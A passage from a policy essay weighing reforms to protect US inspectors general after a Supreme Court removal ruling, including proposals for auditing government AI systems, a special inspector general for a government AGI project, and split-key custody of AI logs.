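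OMB's treatment of CIGIE, the IGs' council, is another reason to doubt the bill's plan to have OMB run the website where IGs publish. After reopening the council, OMB released its money one quarter at a time. CIGIE had committed $3.2 million by the end of January 2026, compared with more than $8.8 million a year earlier, according to CREW.

Keeping CIGIE would not guarantee its independence either. Its chair is now Cheryl Mason, the Veterans Affairs IG, who used to advise that department's secretary. IGs elect the chair, and the president appoints about half of the IGs, so the council will probably come to reflect the views of his appointees. But Mason has defended the need for some way to hold IGs accountable and agreed to carry out GAO's recommendations.

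The House committee approved the bill in July. By September 24 the full House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight. The bill would take effect a year after becoming law.

### Fixed terms and deputies

Many reformers want the opposite of the House bill. In May 2026, a month before *Slaughter*, Eichenthal and colleagues proposed giving IGs fixed terms that do not coincide with their appointer's term, and allowing removal only for cause. The ruling makes for-cause protection doubtful for IGs whom the president appoints, although an older precedent may still support it for those chosen by agency heads. Without such protection, a fixed term would strengthen independence only a little, because the president could still dismiss an IG early, even if doing so might look worse.

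A bill from House Democrats, the *Integrity in Government Act of 2025*, would also limit the grounds for removing some IGs, so it faces the same difficulty. Its other main proposal is an IG for the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB and currently has no IG. This IG would have better access to the offices closest to the president, but the president might well dismiss any IG who used that access.

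Some former IGs still see a way to justify protection from removal. Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* reports on a panel held after the House committee's vote. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed Interior Department IG, mentioned law professor Fernando Laguarda's argument that IGs could rely on *Trump v. Cook*, the ruling that kept a Federal Reserve governor in office. If that ruling depends on the central bank's distinct history, it probably won't help IGs, whose present system dates only from 1978.

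Another proposal from Eichenthal and colleagues depends less on the courts. The Senate would also confirm each IG's first deputy, who would take over if the IG left and was not replaced promptly. A president who dismissed an IG would then get a replacement the Senate had already vetted, instead of an acting IG of his choice. But he could dismiss both at once. The Senate would also have to confirm dozens more people, and it already leaves many IG posts empty.

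### Stronger notice rules

The current notice rule fails because a president who breaks it faces almost no consequences. Under a stronger version, a dismissal could take effect only after Congress has received the reasons and 30 days have passed, and the inspector general would keep her office and computer access until then. Congress could also let her attach a reply to the president's reasons. This would protect her independence for a month and might give her time to publish a report she had nearly finished.

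*Slaughter* leaves more room for delaying an IG's dismissal than for banning it. But a president who expected the courts to reject even a delay could lock the IG out anyway. If the courts took more than a month to rule, the delay would have ended with the IG still locked out.

Greenblatt instead suggested automatic budget cuts if a president dismissed an IG improperly. This may fit better with the Supreme Court's ruling because Congress controls spending. But he pointed out that if the cuts fell on the IG's agency, a president who wanted to shrink that agency could do so by illegally firing its IG. Cutting the White House's budget would avoid this problem. Someone would still have to declare the dismissal improper, and the president would dispute the decision if it came from GAO, whose legal opinions his administration already rejects.

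### Protected budgets

Allison Lerner, a former National Science Foundation IG who once chaired CIGIE, told the panel that collecting contributions from the council's 74 members had been hard to manage and that some IGs might now refuse to pay. She wants Congress to fund CIGIE directly. Eichenthal and colleagues would also forbid punitive cuts to any IG's budget.

Neither proposal would have prevented the shutdown in 2025. CIGIE already had more than $27 million, but OMB would not release it. A better rule would let CIGIE and the IGs release their own funds. Congress already lets the US International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports, do this.

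This rule governs spending rather than dismissal, so *Slaughter* does not directly affect it. It would strengthen IGs' independence and their ability to publish, since CIGIE hosts many of their websites. A president could get around it by appointing an IG who did not want to spend the money on difficult investigations, or by proposing smaller budgets each year, though Congress has so far resisted such cuts.

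### Lists of qualified candidates

Tammy Hull, CIGIE's acting chair until April 2026, told the panel that the council's reviewers no longer give their views on the president's choices for IG, though they still do for IGs whom agencies appoint. Greenblatt wants Congress to write the review of possible nominees into law.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, has stricter requirements for its members. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

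Such a list could keep out people who know nothing about auditing, which would improve both independence and detection. *Slaughter* concerns removal rather than appointment, so it does not prevent Congress from asking for a list. But the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate senior officials, so a binding list would raise a separate constitutional question. An advisory list would work only if the Senate rejected nominees who were not on it. The bipartisan commission that recommends candidates for GAO's top post broke down in 2026, and the president nominated one of his own budget officials.

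Limits on how many of a commission's members can belong to one party are weaker than they used to be. A president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as Donald Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission.

### Moving auditors to Congress

Congress could remove auditors from the president's control by moving them into the legislative branch, where GAO already works. This fits *Slaughter* better than any rule that the president may fire them only for cause, because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work.

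The move could not include every power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The auditors could probably move, but the agents who make arrests and carry out search warrants would have to stay. Today, the two groups can work on the same case. In the housing office, the auditor who noticed four similar contracts could take them to an investigator down the corridor. After a split, she would have to refer the case to another branch of government.

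Auditors from Congress would be more independent, but they would probably have less access. Agencies might treat them as outsiders, as some now treat GAO, and refuse to answer their questions. GAO can sue for records, but in 2002 a court dismissed its best-known suit, which sought information about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Congress later strengthened GAO's right to sue, but an agency could still delay an audit for years.

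Congress would also have to want the auditors' findings. If the president's party controlled both houses, its leaders could ignore those findings or cut the auditors' budget. An IG in the executive branch and GAO in the legislative branch can now examine the same agency. Merging them would leave only one body, which a hostile majority could weaken.

The Integrity Committee is a better candidate for relocation because it only investigates and recommends. Lerner suggested moving it to the Office of Special Counsel, which already does similar inquiries. Greenblatt agreed that the committee should leave CIGIE but warned that a partisan could lead whichever agency took it in. The present special counsel, Charles Baldis, used to work for Senate Republicans. The committee also handles complaints against the special counsel, so he would be responsible for investigating himself. GAO might be better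 because it is harder for a president to influence. *Bowsher* would not prevent the move, since the committee's work involves no executive power.

### Audit units and a central reviewer for AI

Most of these reforms could help an IG who examines AI, but they would not give her the technical skills she needs. Some of those skills could come from the agency audit units and the central reviewer that Caputo proposes for checking each AI system's dossier.

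Audit units inside agencies could watch a system every day and would know when it changed. But their staff would work for the agency's head, who could transfer anyone who asked about a rule that targeted one town. GAO could repeat a sample of each unit's tests to see whether the unit had missed or hidden anything, if the agency gave GAO a working copy of the system. Placing the central reviewer in OMB would give the president influence over both the agency and its examiner.

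Caputo also suggests that GAO and Congress's research and budget offices could run their own AI tools, which would keep part of this work outside the executive. An agency would upload the full record behind a new rule, and a senator's assistant could ask which assumptions drove the cost estimate or how the result would change with different ones. The tools could also warn members about decisions that affected their constituents. This would strengthen detection, and perhaps consequence, because a busy legislator is more likely to act on a specific warning than on a 10,000-page record.

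*Slaughter* is no obstacle, since Congress would only be informing itself. An executive could defeat the tools by uploading incomplete records. Caputo also concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they do not want to.

### A special inspector general for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme case, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The Pentagon's IG and GAO might both have authority to examine such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that they have enough technical expertise, and so proposes a special inspector general, like those Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue that began in 2008.

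The special IG's staff would try to show how the project's safety measures could fail. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could use a formal dissent channel, where a representative would argue their case to keep them anonymous. This could preserve some of the human witnesses who are lost elsewhere when automation replaces employees.

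A specialised office would improve detection, but under *Slaughter* its head would be no harder to dismiss. The president could also classify the project so heavily that the IG could tell Congress very little. Agency heads can already forbid an ordinary IG's audit in some national security cases, so the law creating the new post would need to leave out that exception. The proposal is mainly about accidents and loss of control, and Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as largely a separate subject. A special IG meant to prevent political abuse would therefore need an explicit mandate to examine who was instructing the AI.

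Hastings-Woodhouse would also create a board of technical experts that could stop the project from training or using a new model. Its membership would be based on that of the nuclear safety board, which can only make recommendations. A veto would give the new board's decisions much greater consequences. It would also be an executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss members who voted no. Congress could instead keep the veto for itself by releasing money for each stage only after a vote. That would be slow, and few legislators could judge the technical evidence.

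### Private auditors under public supervision

Another possibility is to hire private firms to test government AI and have a public body supervise them. The United States has checked the auditors of listed companies in this way since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after a series of accounting scandals. The board inspects accounting firms and can punish bad work.

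Private audit firms could pay for scarce technical skills, which would help them find problems, and the president could not dismiss their employees. But if a benefits agency chose and paid its own auditor, the firm would have a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass the agency. It would be better for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to choose the firm, pay it and publish the results.

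A president could still pressure the firm by withholding other government work, which might be worth far more than the audit. The supervisors would also be vulnerable if they were in the executive branch. The accounting board's members answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose commissioners the president can now dismiss. Congress could make GAO the supervisor, but GAO could not exercise executive powers such as fining firms, so it could only stop hiring them.

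### Splitting control of logs

A complete outside copy of an AI system's logs would protect an investigation if the originals were deleted, but whoever held the copy could use it to spy on officials and citizens. To reduce both dangers, the agency could encrypt the copy and split the key so that no single institution holds all of it. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

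Suppose there are five shares, one each for the agency's IG, GAO, a court, and the senior member of each party on a congressional committee. If any three holders can open the logs, blocking an investigation also takes three refusals. A president whose party controlled Congress might be able to count on the IG he appointed and his party's senior committee member, but the other three holders could still open the logs.

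If the president also had a loyal Comptroller General heading GAO, his side would hold three shares and could block an inquiry or open the logs itself to find out who had complained to the IG. Lowering the requirement to two shares would make blocking harder, because it would take four refusals, but it would let the president's IG and his party's leader search the logs on their own. Raising it to four would make spying harder and blocking easier. The best number depends on which danger seems worse, and Congress would have to choose it before knowing who would hold the shares.

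This design mainly strengthens access. *Slaughter* should not prevent Congress or a court from keeping copies of the logs, although a president could object that some are secret or privileged. The simplest way for a president to get around the scheme would be to stop sending the copies, or to give instructions to an AI system that did not keep a log. The holders would notice if the daily copies stopped arriving, but they might never learn about an unlogged system.
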